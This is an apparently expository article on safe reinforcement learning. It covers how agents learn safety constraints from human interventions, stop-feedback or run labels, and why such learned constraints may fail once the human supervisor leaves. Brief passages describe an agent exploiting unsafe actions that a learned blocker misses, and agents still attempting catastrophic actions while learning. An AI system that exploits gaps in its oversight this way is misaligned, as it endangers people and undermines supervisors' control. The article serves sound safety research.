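# Learning safety constraints from sparse human interventions, then acting without a supervisor

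## The setting and the argument that it yields a safe agent

Learning safety constraints from human interventions is an approach within reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) gets better at a task by trying actions and collecting numerical rewards. A person, the supervisor, watches the agent during training and intervenes when the agent is about to do something unacceptable, by blocking the action, replacing it or stopping it midway. The agent uses the record of these interventions to estimate which actions are off limits in which situations. It then does its task without the supervisor, as well as it can within the limits it has learned.

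Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, compared the training phase to a self-driving car with a human ready to take the wheel, and to a learner driving beside a licensed driver. They also distinguished poor performance from catastrophe. A car may drive slowly while it learns, but hitting a pedestrian is unacceptable from the first minute of training, and only actions of that kind call for an intervention. They deliberately left "catastrophe" otherwise informal, so that the supervisor's decisions specify what counts as one.

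### States, actions, rewards and constraints

The usual model is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a transition function $T(s' \mid s,a)$ giving the probability of each next state, a reward function $r(s,a)$, a discount factor $\gamma$ that makes later rewards count for less, and a distribution over starting states. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability that the agent picks each action in each state. A run is a sequence of states and actions, and its return is the discounted sum of its rewards, $\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)$. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest expected return.

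"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. Likewise, whether the constraints forbid an action depends only on the state in which the agent takes it. A rule such as "no more than three trips an hour" fits the model only if the state includes a count of trips.

A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost $c(s,a)$ and a threshold $\epsilon$. The agent now has to solve

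$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le \epsilon .$$

*A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) calls a constraint hard when the threshold equals the lowest cost any run can have, usually zero, and soft when it is higher. A soft constraint allows a very costly action if its probability is small enough. For example, if hitting someone has a cost of 1, the threshold is 0.01 and costs are not discounted, a policy that hits someone in one run out of a hundred satisfies the constraint.

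The supervisor's standard is a hard constraint. A constrained pair is a state and an action that the agent must not take in that state, whatever the reward. Because the threshold is zero, it matters only whether a pair's cost is nonzero, not how large it is. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) therefore defines the constraint set as $C = \{(s,a) : c(s,a) \neq 0\}$. We call this the true constraint set. Nobody has written it down, and the supervisor knows it at most implicitly. The agent has an estimate $\hat{C}$, the learned constraint set.

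The estimate can go wrong in two ways. A miss is a pair in $C$ that $\hat{C}$ permits, and a false alarm is a permitted pair that $\hat{C}$ forbids. Misses can hurt people, while false alarms reduce the agent's return and can eliminate it if they block every route to the goal.

Theoretical guarantees often allow some probability of failure. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021) fix a tolerated failure probability $\delta$, require the discounted probability of entering an unsafe state to stay below it, and prove that this problem is a constrained Markov decision process with a cost of 1 for entering an unsafe state. A stronger guarantee may not be possible with learned components, but small probabilities add up over a machine's working life. If each run independently has a 1% chance of failure, a machine that makes 100 runs a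 day has about a 63% chance of failing at least once each day.

The training phase is the period with a supervisor. In Saunders and colleagues' scheme, the supervisor sees the current state $s$ and the agent's proposed action $a$ at every time step. If the pair is catastrophic, the supervisor sends a safe action $a^*$ to the environment instead, and the agent receives a penalty in place of the reward. Otherwise the action goes through. Either way, the pair is added to a dataset and labelled as blocked or not blocked. Other schemes require less work from the supervisor. In *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025), the human only has to end a run once it becomes unsafe, which is easier than steering the robot back. The deployment phase begins when the supervisor has left.

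### A cart with four routes

To illustrate these definitions, suppose a cart has to get from a depot to a goal. Each step subtracts 1 from the return, reaching the goal adds 10, and there is no discounting. Four routes lead out of the depot.

| Route | Steps | Return | Constrained pair on the route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing | 2 | 8 | The second step; the cart can still turn back before it |
| Ramp | 2 | 8 | The second step, which is the only action available on the ramp |
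| Back door | 3 | 7 | The third step; the cart never tried this route in training |
| Long aisle | 4 | 6 | None |

The true constraint set holds three pairs: going on from the edge of the crossing, rolling on from the ramp, and going through the back door. The first step onto the ramp is not in the set, since nothing bad happens at that moment. But it leads to a trap state, from which every course of action leads to a constrained pair. The supervisor can still stop the cart on the ramp and end the run during training, but nobody can do so in deployment.

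The cart's best return is 8 if it ignores the constraints and 6 if it stays safe, so safety lowers its best return by 2. Every unsafe route also has a higher return than the safe one. This makes misses worse than their number suggests, because an agent that optimises well takes the best route the learned set permits. If the set rules out the crossing and the ramp but misses the back door, the agent takes the back door, for a return of 7. Missing a fifth route with a return of only 5 would do no harm, because the agent would still choose the safe route.

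### Why learn the constraints apart from the reward

A single reward function with large penalties for unacceptable actions could replace the constraint, but the agent would still take such an action whenever the alternatives were worth less. With a penalty of 5 on the crossing, the crossing is worth 3 to the cart and the aisle is worth 6, so the cart takes the aisle. If building works lengthen the aisle to 12 steps, its value falls to −2 and the cart takes the crossing, which a constraint would have prevented. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) reports the same tendency in Safety Gym, a suite of simulated tasks, where unconstrained reinforcement learning reached high returns while violating the safety constraints. A penalty larger than any possible return removes the incentive in theory, but in the Atari experiments of Saunders and colleagues, agents under such penalties never completely stopped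 causing catastrophes.

The reward is also easier to write down than the safety cost. *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car, whose reward can simply be the time to the destination. Its cost function has to cover aggressive lane changes and risky overtakes, account for every other vehicle and pedestrian in the scene, and settle judgements on which people differ. Liu and colleagues give the example of merging on a highway, where the safe gap between cars depends on speed, congestion and the weather. Most drivers would know when to grab the wheel, even though few could state the rule. William Saunders made the point more generally in *Q&A with William Saunders* (2020), saying that in many situations it is easier to check whether an action is safe than to specify the best one.

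The rule about the crossing does not depend on which goal the cart is heading for, so ideally it would be learned once and reused. Chirra and colleagues used a learned cost function to train a second agent, with a different body, from scratch and without new feedback. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (2023) tests whether learned constraints transfer to new goals in the same grid and to a grid with different dynamics. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) argues that learned rewards transfer efficiently to new tasks only if the method treats safety explicitly.

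If the safety constraints are learned separately from the reward, the reward has to come from another source, because interventions do not supply it. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) shows this with a simulated lunar lander, where an overseer intervenes when the craft descends too fast near the ground. An agent that learned only to avoid interventions did so by staying away from the ground altogether, just as a cart could avoid them by never leaving the depot.

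The setting assumes a known reward and unknown constraints. Work that infers constraints from expert demonstrations often makes the same assumption because, as *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (2022) explains, it is hard to tell whether observed behaviour obeys a constraint, maximises a reward or does both. For example, an expert who always drives down the long aisle may be avoiding the crossing, or may have something to collect in the aisle.

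### Why the supervisor leaves, and what stays behind

Human supervision is slow and expensive. Saunders and colleagues say a person can't feasibly watch an agent for 100 million time steps, an ordinary amount of training for the game-playing agents they studied. Their scheme also needs an environment slow enough for a person to react, which rules out inherently fast tasks. Even a supervisor who is watching may act too late. Saunders said in the 2020 interview that safety drivers can find it difficult to notice trouble and intervene in time.

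"Deployment without a human" can mean either that a learned blocker stays on or that the policy acts alone. A blocker is a classifier that imitates the supervisor's decisions. It receives every action the agent proposes and stops those it classifies as constrained. In the scheme of Saunders and colleagues, the blocker takes over from the human and "never stops overseeing the agent". Saunders also described the second case in *Q&A with William Saunders*, saying that the agent should eventually stop proposing the blocked actions and arrive at a policy "which should then be safe for deployment".

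The cart can be safe with a blocker and unsafe without one. Suppose its policy still heads for the crossing every time, and the supervisor has always turned it round at the edge. With an accurate blocker in the supervisor's place, the cart goes out one step, comes back one step and then takes the aisle. It stays safe but takes six steps, for a poor return of 4. Without the blocker, the same policy drives straight across. A policy behind a blocker can keep proposing bad actions indefinitely, with some loss of return, but a policy that acts alone must have learned to avoid them.

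The blocker has to correctly classify every action the agent tries. An agent that keeps learning with a blocker in place may find unsafe actions that the blocker misses and exploit them.

Why would anyone give up the blocker? Wagener and colleagues observe that a protective mechanism may rely on resources that exist only during training, such as heavy online planning. Their algorithm, SAILR, aims at a policy that is safe after training and with the mechanism switched off. It uses an automatic overseer in place of a human, together with a backup policy that is safe from the starting state with high probability. Whenever the learner proposes an action that looks too much worse for safety than what the backup policy would do, the backup policy takes over. For the learner the run ends there with a reward of −1, so an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm teaches it to stop provoking takeovers.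 If the intervention rule meets certain conditions, then

$$\text{failure}(\hat{\pi}) \;\le\; \text{failure}(\mu) + \varepsilon ,$$

where $\hat{\pi}$ is the deployed policy, $\mu$ the backup policy, and $\varepsilon$ the amount by which the learner falls short of the optimum in the modified problem. "Failure" is the discounted probability of entering an unsafe state.

This is about as clean a statement as one could hope for about a policy that acts alone, but Wagener and colleagues assume that the unsafe states are known in advance, which is more than a human supervisor can offer. When an agent learns from human interventions, finding out what is unsafe is a large part of the problem.

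*Autonomous Learning From Success and Failure* (2025) tests experimentally whether a policy has learned to avoid a danger zone. During training, an outside rule blocks any action that would enter the zone. At evaluation, these interventions are all turned off, so the agent must rely on what its policy has learned. The paper states that this is no formal guarantee.

Some recent robotics work reduces the human supervisor's role without eliminating it. In *UniIntervene++* (2026), a learned intervention agent decides when to step in, which correction to make and when to hand control back. This saves much of the supervisor's labour, but a human must still be available to take over if needed.

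### The argument in five premises

The case for trusting such an agent once the supervisor has gone can be set out as five premises:

1. Interventions, and their absence, reveal which pairs are constrained.
2. The few pairs that receive labels suffice to settle the rest.
3. Optimising the task under the learned constraint set respects that set.
4. The supervisor's departure does not change how the agent behaves.
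5. Deployment presents the kinds of situation that training covered.

Let $K$ be the set of pairs from situations of the kind that training covered. By premise 1, the labels are correct, and by premise 2, they generalize so that $\hat{C}$ agrees with $C$ everywhere in $K$. By premise 3, the trained policy takes no pair in $\hat{C}$, and by premise 4, this remains true after the supervisor leaves. By premise 5, every pair the agent meets in deployment is in $K$. So every pair the agent takes is in $K$ and outside $\hat{C}$, and therefore outside $C$.

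The argument is valid, and its premises are stronger than safety requires. It is enough that $\hat{C}$ contains every constrained pair in $K$, so false alarms from an overcautious supervisor lower the return but do not undermine the conclusion. Any doubt about the conclusion must therefore be about the premises, and the cart example suggests where each could fail.

At the crossing, the supervisor blocks the second step and the cart gets a label, so premise 1 looks harmless. The absence of an intervention is harder to interpret. The supervisor doesn't intervene in the aisle, which is safe, but also need not intervene on the first step onto the ramp, even though that step dooms the run. A supervisor who has looked away doesn't intervene either.

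Premise 2 is easy to accept for a cart with about a dozen pairs but hard to accept for a car with a camera. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, argues that training data in general determine behaviour only on a narrow slice of inputs, and that infinitely many functions fit that slice but differ elsewhere. The function the agent learns depends on the learning method as well as on the labels.

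The ramp tests premise 3. Suppose the cart has learned that rolling on is forbidden, but applies the learned set only to its next action. It will go up the ramp, because the first step is permitted, and reach a point where no action is. To avoid this, it has to consider where its next action leads. Pronovost and colleagues state formally that an action that never draws an intervention may still have no place in an intervention-free policy, because it leads to states where an intervention is unavoidable. Saunders and colleagues avoided this difficulty by testing only catastrophes that are "locally avoidable", meaning that a correction just beforehand still averts them. This is true of the crossing, but not of the ramp once the cart is on it.

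Premise 4 fails for the cart that heads for the crossing and relies on someone to turn it round. It may also fail more slowly. Saunders and colleagues found that an agent which had mastered its game still attempted catastrophic actions at a low rate as long as it kept learning. If the blocker stays on, the argument depends much less on premises 3 and 4, because the blocker enforces the learned set at each step whatever the policy proposes. However, it does not help on the ramp unless it also blocks the way up, and it does not correct a miss.

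The example includes the back door to illustrate premise 5. The back door has no label, so a cart that treats unlabelled pairs as permitted will value that route at 7 and prefer it to the aisle as soon as it considers it. AISI links this kind of gap to settings where a single error could cause large-scale harm, and expects such errors to arise partly from distribution shift, a difference between the situations met in training and those met in deployment.

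Premises 2 and 5 are not independent, because both depend on how widely one draws $K$. Confidence in the argument therefore can't be calculated by multiplying the confidence in each of the five premises, which would give about 59% if each were 90% likely and independent. If $K$ covers only the routes that the cart actually drove, the labels may well determine the right answer everywhere inside it, but the back door lies outside, and premise 5 is false on the first day that the cart goes there. If $K$ is wide enough to include the back door, premise 5 holds, but premise 2 then requires the labels to determine the right answer for a door that no supervisor ever saw the cart approach.

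## What an intervention, and its absence, tells the agent

Premise 1 is that interventions, and their absence, reveal which pairs are constrained. How far this is true depends partly on how the supervisor intervenes. Suppose the cart is at the edge of the crossing and about to enter it. The supervisor can prevent this in at least four ways, and each leaves the agent with a different record.

| What the supervisor does | What the agent can record | What stays open |
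|---|---|---|
| Blocks the action | The state, the proposed action and the label "blocked" | Which other actions would be acceptable there |
| Substitutes another action | The same, plus one action the supervisor finds acceptable | Whether the remaining actions are acceptable |
| Stops the run | The state where the run ended and the policy the agent was following | Whether the next action was at fault or something further ahead |
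| Takes over for a while | The state where the takeover began and the supervisor's own actions | What the supervisor wanted to prevent, and which of those actions safety required |

A block gives the clearest label, because the supervisor has judged a single state-action pair. A substitution adds an example of a safe action. Stopping the run is easy for the supervisor, but the agent has to work out what danger the supervisor foresaw. A takeover yields the most data and is probably the hardest to interpret. If the supervisor drives the cart back to the depot and down the aisle, those steps are presumably all permitted, but the cart can't infer whether the aisle was necessary for safety or just the supervisor's preference.

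### Two senses of "sparse"

Interventions can be sparse for two unrelated reasons. The supervisor may watch every step while the agent rarely attempts anything forbidden. Or the supervisor may watch only part of the time, so that many forbidden actions go through unseen. The resulting logs can look the same, with long stretches of silence and an occasional intervention. But under full-time supervision, a silent pass means that someone saw the action and accepted it, while under part-time supervision there may have been nobody looking. (In neither case does silence bear directly on a pair the agent never tried, such as the back door.)

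A small calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose 10% of pairs are constrained. A full-time supervisor intervenes with probability 0.8 when the agent attempts a constrained pair and with probability 0.01 when the pair is permitted. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a pair is constrained after one intervention is

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.8}{0.1 \times 0.8 + 0.9 \times 0.01} \approx 0.90,$$

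and after one silent pass it is

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.2}{0.1 \times 0.2 + 0.9 \times 0.99} \approx 0.022.$$

The pair starts at odds of 1 to 9. An intervention multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.01 = 80, and a pass without one multiplies them by 0.2/0.99, or about 0.2. Both are informative here, though an intervention moves the odds much further.

Now suppose the supervisor watches a random 10% of the time and nobody records when. The two intervention probabilities fall to 0.08 and 0.001. Their ratio is still 80, so an intervention is as informative as before. A silent pass now provides very little evidence, lowering the probability only from 10% to 9.3%. It takes about 20 silent passes to lower it as far as one did under full-time supervision. The obvious fix is to record when the supervisor is watching and count silence only then.

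### Repeated silence and blind spots

If the agent takes the same pair several times and the supervisor's lapses are independent, the evidence accumulates quickly. After three silent passes, the probability that the pair is constrained is

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.2^3}{0.1 \times 0.2^3 + 0.9 \times 0.99^3} \approx 0.0009,$$

or 0.09%.

Independence is a strong assumption, though. The supervisor's 20% of misses may instead come from a lasting blind spot, such as a shelf that hides part of the floor or a door that the supervisor doesn't know opens onto a stairwell. In that case, a supervisor who misses a pair once misses it every time, so the chance of three silent passes over a constrained pair is 0.2 rather than 0.008. The probability that the pair is constrained then stays at 2.2%, no matter how many more silent passes follow.

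Of 10,000 pairs with this prior that have each passed three times without an intervention, we would expect about 9 to be constrained if the supervisor's lapses are independent, and about 220 if they come from a blind spot. Either number may be too many for an agent that optimises well.

Random lapses and a blind spot would produce different data. With random lapses, a constrained pair that has drawn one intervention should still go unblocked about 20% of the time when the agent tries it again. With a blind spot, constrained pairs outside it should draw an intervention on every attempt. A developer could therefore replay blocked situations to the same supervisor and count how often the supervisor now fails to intervene. This helps diagnose the problem, but locating the blind spot takes a second supervisor with different blind spots.

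Premise 1 therefore seems roughly right about interventions by a competent supervisor. For silence, it also requires that the supervisor was watching and that their lapses vary from one pass to the next.

### A model of when people press stop

So far the supervisor has reacted to one pair at a time, but people who watch a machine usually look ahead. Poletti, Testolin and Tschiatschek (2023), in *Learning Constraints From Human Stop-Feedback in Reinforcement Learning*, propose a model of this. Their supervisor can only stop the run, which sends the agent back to its starting state. The probability of a stop in state $s$, when the agent follows policy $\pi$, is

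$$P(\text{stop} \mid s, \pi) = 1 - \exp\Big(-\alpha \, \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \beta^t c(s_t,a_t) \,\Big|\, s_0 = s, \pi\Big]\Big).$$

The expectation is the discounted cost ahead if the agent continues from $s$. The factor $\beta$, between 0 and 1, sets how far ahead the supervisor looks. Near 0, only the next action counts, while near 1, distant costs count almost as much as immediate ones. Because $\beta$ describes the supervisor, it need not equal the task's discount factor $\gamma$. The multiplier $\alpha$ sets how readily the supervisor reacts to a given expected cost. Tschiatschek, Poletti and Testolin (2023) call it the supervisor's "worriedness" in *Learning Constraints From Human Stop-Feedback*, a poster on the same work. The exponential converts the expected cost into a probability, which is 0 if no cost lies ahead and approaches 1 as the expected cost grows.

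For the cart, let $c$ be 1 for a constrained pair and 0 otherwise, with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.8$. When the cart is at the edge of the crossing and about to continue, the expected cost is 1 and the probability of a stop is 63%. One step earlier, at the depot, the cost counts as 0.8 because it is a step further away, and the probability of a stop is 55%. If the supervisor decides independently at each step, the probability of a stop before the crossing is $1 - e^{-1.8}$, or about 83%. A more worried supervisor, with $\alpha = 3$, would stop the cart at the edge 95% of the time.

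The numbers are the same for the ramp. A supervisor who only blocks constrained pairs would let the cart onto the ramp, but one who follows this model has a 55% chance of stopping it at the depot. This is an advantage of stop-feedback for trap states, but a stop at the depot doesn't identify the pair at fault. The learner has to store the policy along with the state, work out where that policy was heading, and look for a cost function that makes the observed stops likely. The inference also depends on the supervisor judging the agent's intentions correctly, because the relevant policy is the one the supervisor believes the agent is following.

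In this model, the probability of silence is $\exp(-\alpha \times \text{expected cost})$. After silence at the edge of the crossing, the odds that continuing is constrained fall to 0.37 times their earlier value if $\alpha = 1$, and to 0.05 times if $\alpha = 3$. The learner has to assume a value of $\alpha$, and if the supervisor is less attentive than it assumes, it will treat silence as stronger evidence of safety than it is and miss constrained pairs. Poletti and colleagues collect "safe" data from runs that received no stop, whereas the pseudocode on the poster records every step without a stop as safe, including the earlier steps of a run that the supervisor later stopped. Recording steps this way is valid as long as the learner weights them by the formula. A learner that treated them all as certainly safe would mark the first step towards the crossing as safe just because the supervisor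 waited until the edge to intervene.

Because $\alpha$ multiplies the cost in the formula, the learner can't tell from the stops alone whether the supervisor is nervous or the environment is dangerous. This wouldn't matter much for a hard constraint, but the learner in this work subtracts the estimated cost from the reward, so the scale of the cost affects what it does. The formula also has no term for supervisor errors. It gives a stop probability of exactly zero when no cost lies ahead, so even one mistaken stop forces the learner to put some cost on the agent's path. Including the 1% rate of unnecessary interventions from the earlier calculation would be one way to allow for mistaken stops.

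Poletti and colleagues tested the approach in Safety Gym with a simple agent that moves on a plane towards a goal among five fixed hazards. They first trained the agent for 500 epochs to reach the goal as fast as possible, ignoring the hazards. It then had 100 interactions with a simulated supervisor who followed the formula with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.8$ and gave 10 items of feedback each time. For comparison, they trained agents without feedback for 500, 2,500 and 5,500 epochs. Over ten episodes of 10,000 time steps, the agent with feedback collected on average about five times the reward of the best of these and violated fewer constraints. Avoiding hazards probably raised the reward because the environment resets whenever the agent hits one, so an agent that ignores them keeps having to start again.

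The simulated supervisor generated stops from the same formula that the learner used to interpret them, so the experiment tests the inference but not whether people stop the agent as the formula predicts. To test that, the team showed 100 volunteers nine videos of an agent without feedback that hit at most one hazard per episode. Each video lasted 5,000 time steps, and the volunteers reported whether they would stop the agent and at which time step. The team compared their answers with stops generated by the model for horizons of 0.7, 0.9, 0.97 and 0.98, keeping $\alpha$ at 1. In three of the four episodes the team plotted, the median human stopping time was close to the model's for at least one of the horizons.

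This is moderately encouraging, but a model has a fair chance of landing near a median when its horizon can be any of four values in each episode. A learner needs one horizon that works for a given supervisor in every episode. The volunteers also picked a time step from a recording, so the study doesn't measure how quickly they would have reacted to a live machine.

### Late, mistaken and over-cautious interventions

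Reaction time matters because a late intervention labels the wrong pair. Suppose the supervisor means to block a constrained pair but reacts one step late. The log then records a miss on the constrained pair and a false alarm on the harmless pair after it. With the numbers used above, the probability that the first pair is constrained falls to 2.2%, and for the second pair it rises to 90%. If the agent acts ten times a second and the supervisor needs half a second to respond, the intervention comes five steps too late. The learner can allow for this by treating each of the last several steps as a possible cause of the intervention, but then it has to work out which one was responsible.

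Occasional mistakes do less damage if they are independent and the agent revisits the pair. If the supervisor intervenes on one visit and not on another, the probability that the pair is constrained is 64%, and a few more visits will usually show whether it is. The agent may never revisit a rare pair, so someone has to check the labels by hand, as Saunders and colleagues did when they corrected wrong labels in the Atari game Road Runner.

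An over-cautious supervisor can mislead a learner about where the danger is. Suppose the supervisor always stops the cart at the depot when it heads for the crossing. A learner that assumes a short horizon will infer that the first step is dangerous, while one that assumes a long horizon will infer that the danger may be further on. The two will disagree about whether it is safe to take the first step and then turn onto another route. Some supervisors also intervene when the agent is performing badly but is not in danger. A model based on a gap in expected return fits these interventions better than one based on danger.

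### Labels on whole runs

A supervisor who finds it hard to intervene at the right moment could instead watch a whole run and then say whether anything unacceptable happened. This takes less work per step, and reaction time no longer matters, but it is harder to tell which steps caused the problem.

Chirra and colleagues divide each run into segments, which may be as long as the run or as short as one step. The evaluator marks a segment unsafe if the agent was in an unsafe state at any point in it. If $p(s,a)$ is the estimated probability that a pair is safe, the probability that a whole segment is safe is the product of $p(s_t,a_t)$ over its steps. In principle one could fit $p$ to the labels directly. In practice the product collapses in long segments: 500 steps that are each 99% likely to be safe give a product below 1%, and training becomes unstable. So the method gives every step the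 label of its segment and trains an ordinary classifier on the steps. The best possible classifier then outputs

$$p^*(s,a) = \frac{d_g(s,a)}{d_g(s,a) + d_b(s,a)},$$

where $d_g$ and $d_b$ measure how often the pair occurs in safe and unsafe segments. The agent treats a pair as forbidden if $p^*$ is below one half.

Suppose the cart drives over the crossing in three runs, and in a fourth it turns back at the edge and takes the aisle. Going on from the edge occurs only in unsafe runs, so its $p^*$ is correctly 0. The first step towards the crossing occurs in three unsafe runs and one safe one, so its $p^*$ is 0.25 and the cart wrongly treats it as forbidden. The cart also treats the first step onto the ramp as forbidden, because it occurs only in unsafe runs. This is technically another false alarm, but it is useful because it keeps the cart out of the trap state.

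The agent can also learn to treat a necessary step as unsafe. If all four routes started with the same step out of a charging bay and most early runs ended badly, the cart would learn not to leave the bay. It might then never collect the safe runs that would show the step is safe. Chirra and colleagues expect such errors to shrink with more data or shorter segments, and prove that they are certain to disappear only when each segment is a single step.

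The learned costs err only on the side of caution, because an unsafe pair makes every segment that contains it unsafe. A policy that is safe under the learned costs is therefore also safe under the true ones. This guarantee requires correct labels and feedback on every state, so it doesn't cover the back door.

Chirra and colleagues used whole-episode labels in seven of eleven benchmark tasks. The other four needed a label for every step because they had small obstacles that the agent touched only briefly. The driving simulations also needed a label for every step, because an untrained driver was so unsafe that every long segment would have been marked unsafe, leaving the learner with no safe segments for comparison. In seven of the eleven tasks, the method achieved about 80% of the performance of the best run of an agent that knew the true costs. In Point Circle, a task with whole-episode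 labels, the method had a return of 36.4 and violations on 1.9% of steps, compared with 45.3 and 0.4% for the agent that knew the true costs. A script with access to the true costs supplied all the feedback, so these results don't show how the method handles human error.

In *TraCeS*, Low, Gong and Kumar (2026) fit the product directly. They assume that a violation can't be undone, so the probability of "no violation yet" can only fall as a run goes on. A recurrent neural network, which keeps a running summary of the steps so far, outputs a factor between 0 and 1 for each step, and the product of the factors is the predicted probability that the run is still acceptable. To keep training stable, they prevent any single factor from getting too close to 0. The lower a step's factor, the more the step is blamed for a violation. The negative logarithm of the factor serves as the step's cost in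 an ordinary constrained reinforcement-learning algorithm.

Since the network fits the label of the whole run, it doesn't have to give every step of an unacceptable run a low factor. A step that also appears often in acceptable runs can keep a factor near 1. But no method can separate steps that always occur together. On the ramp, factors of 0.1 and 0.1 for the two steps give the same product as 1 and 0.01, so both pairs fit the whole-run labels equally well.

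Intermediate labels help locate a violation. If the supervisor accepts a run up to step 20 and rejects it up to step 40, the violation happened between steps 21 and 40. In their main experiments, Low and colleagues used these labels every 5 or 20 steps and started from an estimator trained on existing data. A run was unacceptable if its total cost exceeded 25, but the agent wasn't given this limit. Average costs stayed below the limit in all 12 tasks, with roughly 2,600 to 8,800 labelled runs per task. Chirra and colleagues' method, which was given the limit, often had much lower costs in the same comparison but exceeded the limit in one task.

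Results are worse when the labels are sparser or noisier. With 5,000 runs labelled only at the end, average costs exceeded the limit in two of four tasks, reaching 50.8 in one of them, HalfCheetah (a simulated two-legged runner). With 1,000 labelled runs and 5% of the labels flipped at random, the average cost in Hopper, a one-legged jumper, rose from 18.0 to 33.9. With 20% flipped, the average cost exceeded the limit in three of the four tasks tested. Low and colleagues describe the method as robust to moderate noise, which seems fair for three of the tasks but not for Hopper.

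They also ran a small test with a human annotator, who labelled 100 HalfCheetah episodes for each training run according to whether the agent fell within 150 steps. The agents had no other reward. Over three training runs with ten evaluations each, the agent stayed upright in 66.7% of evaluations, compared with 50.0% for Chirra and colleagues' method. So a person's coarse labels carry usable information, but the better agent still fell in a third of its evaluations.

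These benchmarks also set an easier standard than a hard constraint. By default, the method aims for only 90% acceptable runs, and a run becomes unacceptable only when its total cost passes 25. The step that flips the label may therefore be no worse than the 25 costly steps before it. Under a hard constraint, the label would flip at the first constrained pair, which should make it easier to identify the step responsible, but violations would presumably also be much rarer in the data.

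### Corrections that give a direction

At the other extreme, the supervisor can tell the agent which way to go. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback*, use corrections such as "left" or "up", without asking how far. Their robots use model predictive control (MPC): the robot plans a short sequence of actions with a model of its own dynamics, carries out the first one, and plans again. The plan $\xi$ has to satisfy a constraint of the form

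$$g_\theta(\xi) = \phi_0(\xi) + \theta_1 \phi_1(\xi) + \dots + \theta_r \phi_r(\xi) \le 0,$$

where the designer chooses the features $\phi$ and the robot has to learn the $r$ weights $\theta$.

The method starts with a box of candidate weights $\theta$ and uses each correction to discard some of them. It assumes that a correction points, on average, towards a plan that is better for the task and safety combined, with safety counting for more as the robot nears the boundary. It also assumes that the robot was still in the safe region when the correction came. Each assumption gives a linear inequality in $\theta$, and the robot drops every candidate that violates either one. For its next plan, it uses the centre of the largest ellipsoid that fits inside the remaining set. Xie and colleagues prove that with this choice each correction removes at least a fraction $1/r$ of the remaining volume,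 where $r$ is the number of weights, which limits the number of corrections needed. The guaranteed fraction is half with two weights but only 5% with 20, so the limit is much looser for complicated constraints.

If no candidate in the box fits the supervisor's intentions, the estimate moves towards the edge of the box, and the algorithm can report that its set of candidates was probably wrong. This is useful because few methods for learning constraints can detect when they cannot represent the true constraint.

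In a simulated pendulum task with two unknown weights, the directional method needed about 12 corrections on average, compared with about 240 for a method that also used the size of each correction. Xie and colleagues also tested a baseline that assumes each correction happens close to the safety boundary. When the simulated human corrected the pendulum further from the boundary, the baseline learned the wrong weights, while the directional method still found the right ones. This supports the worry that over-cautious supervisors can mislead a learner that assumes people intervene only at the last moment.

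Fifteen participants then used a keyboard to teach two simulated robots, a drone that had to fly through a narrow gate and an arm that had to reach through a slot. Each participant did ten trials per robot, with at most 25 corrections per trial. Both robots succeeded in 89.3% of trials, with about 16 corrections per successful trial. The participants also taught a real arm to pour water into a sink while moving past it, by pushing the arm in the right direction. It succeeded in 84.0% of trials after an average of 6.9 corrections. This is little human effort compared with labelling thousands of runs, although the robots also started with a model of their dynamics and a short list of suitable features.

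Wrong corrections were the main cause of failure. In one drone trial, the participant pressed "up" by mistake at the start and never got the drone back on course, because the method can only remove candidate weights. If a wrong correction removes the true weights, no later correction can restore them, whereas in the Bayesian calculation a mistake only shifts the odds and later evidence can shift them back. A late emergency stop can also remove the true weights, because the method treats all motion before the stop as safe, even if the robot had already left the safe region. Xie and colleagues suggest relaxing the inequalities or filtering out suspicious corrections, but leave both to future work.

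The drone experiment also shows that a lack of interventions reveals little about places the learner never visited. All the targets were above the gate, so the drone kept climbing and participants corrected it mostly near the top edge. The learned boundary matched the top edge but not the bottom one, and Xie and colleagues expect the drone to fail if given a new target below the gate.

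## Inferring the whole constraint set from a few labelled actions

Premise 2 is that the few labelled pairs are enough to determine the rest. Suppose every label is correct. The cart's four routes contain 11 steps, not counting turning back. If the cart has tried the crossing, the ramp and the aisle under supervision, it has labels for eight steps and none for the three on the back-door route. Each of those three could be constrained or not, so $2^3 = 8$ constraint sets fit the labels equally well. With 100 unlabelled pairs, about $10^{30}$ sets would fit.

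Driving the aisle another thousand times would still leave eight candidates. To choose between them, the learner needs a rule in addition to the labels.

### Three rules for unlabelled pairs

| Rule | Verdict on the back door | Route taken | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permit whatever the supervisor never blocked | All three steps permitted | Back door | 7, with a violation |
| Permit only what the cart did without an intervention | All three steps forbidden | Long aisle | 6 |
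| Generalise by features, such as "people nearby" | Third step forbidden, if the feature is right | Long aisle | 6 |

The first rule picks the only one of the eight candidate sets that leaves the whole route through the back door open. The second rule picks the opposite extreme, which is correct here, but it would also forbid a back door that opened onto an empty yard, and that would reduce the cart's return by 1. The second rule is also hard to apply literally outside a toy example. A car's camera never records exactly the same image twice, so "what the car did before" has to mean "something similar to what it did before", and similarity depends on features.

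The third rule forbids steps with people nearby, assuming the cart can detect them. It fits all eight labels because the supervisor blocked the cart at the crossing and on the ramp, where there were people, and let it pass wherever there were none. The rule would also block the back door if people were walking there, but permit it if the yard were empty.

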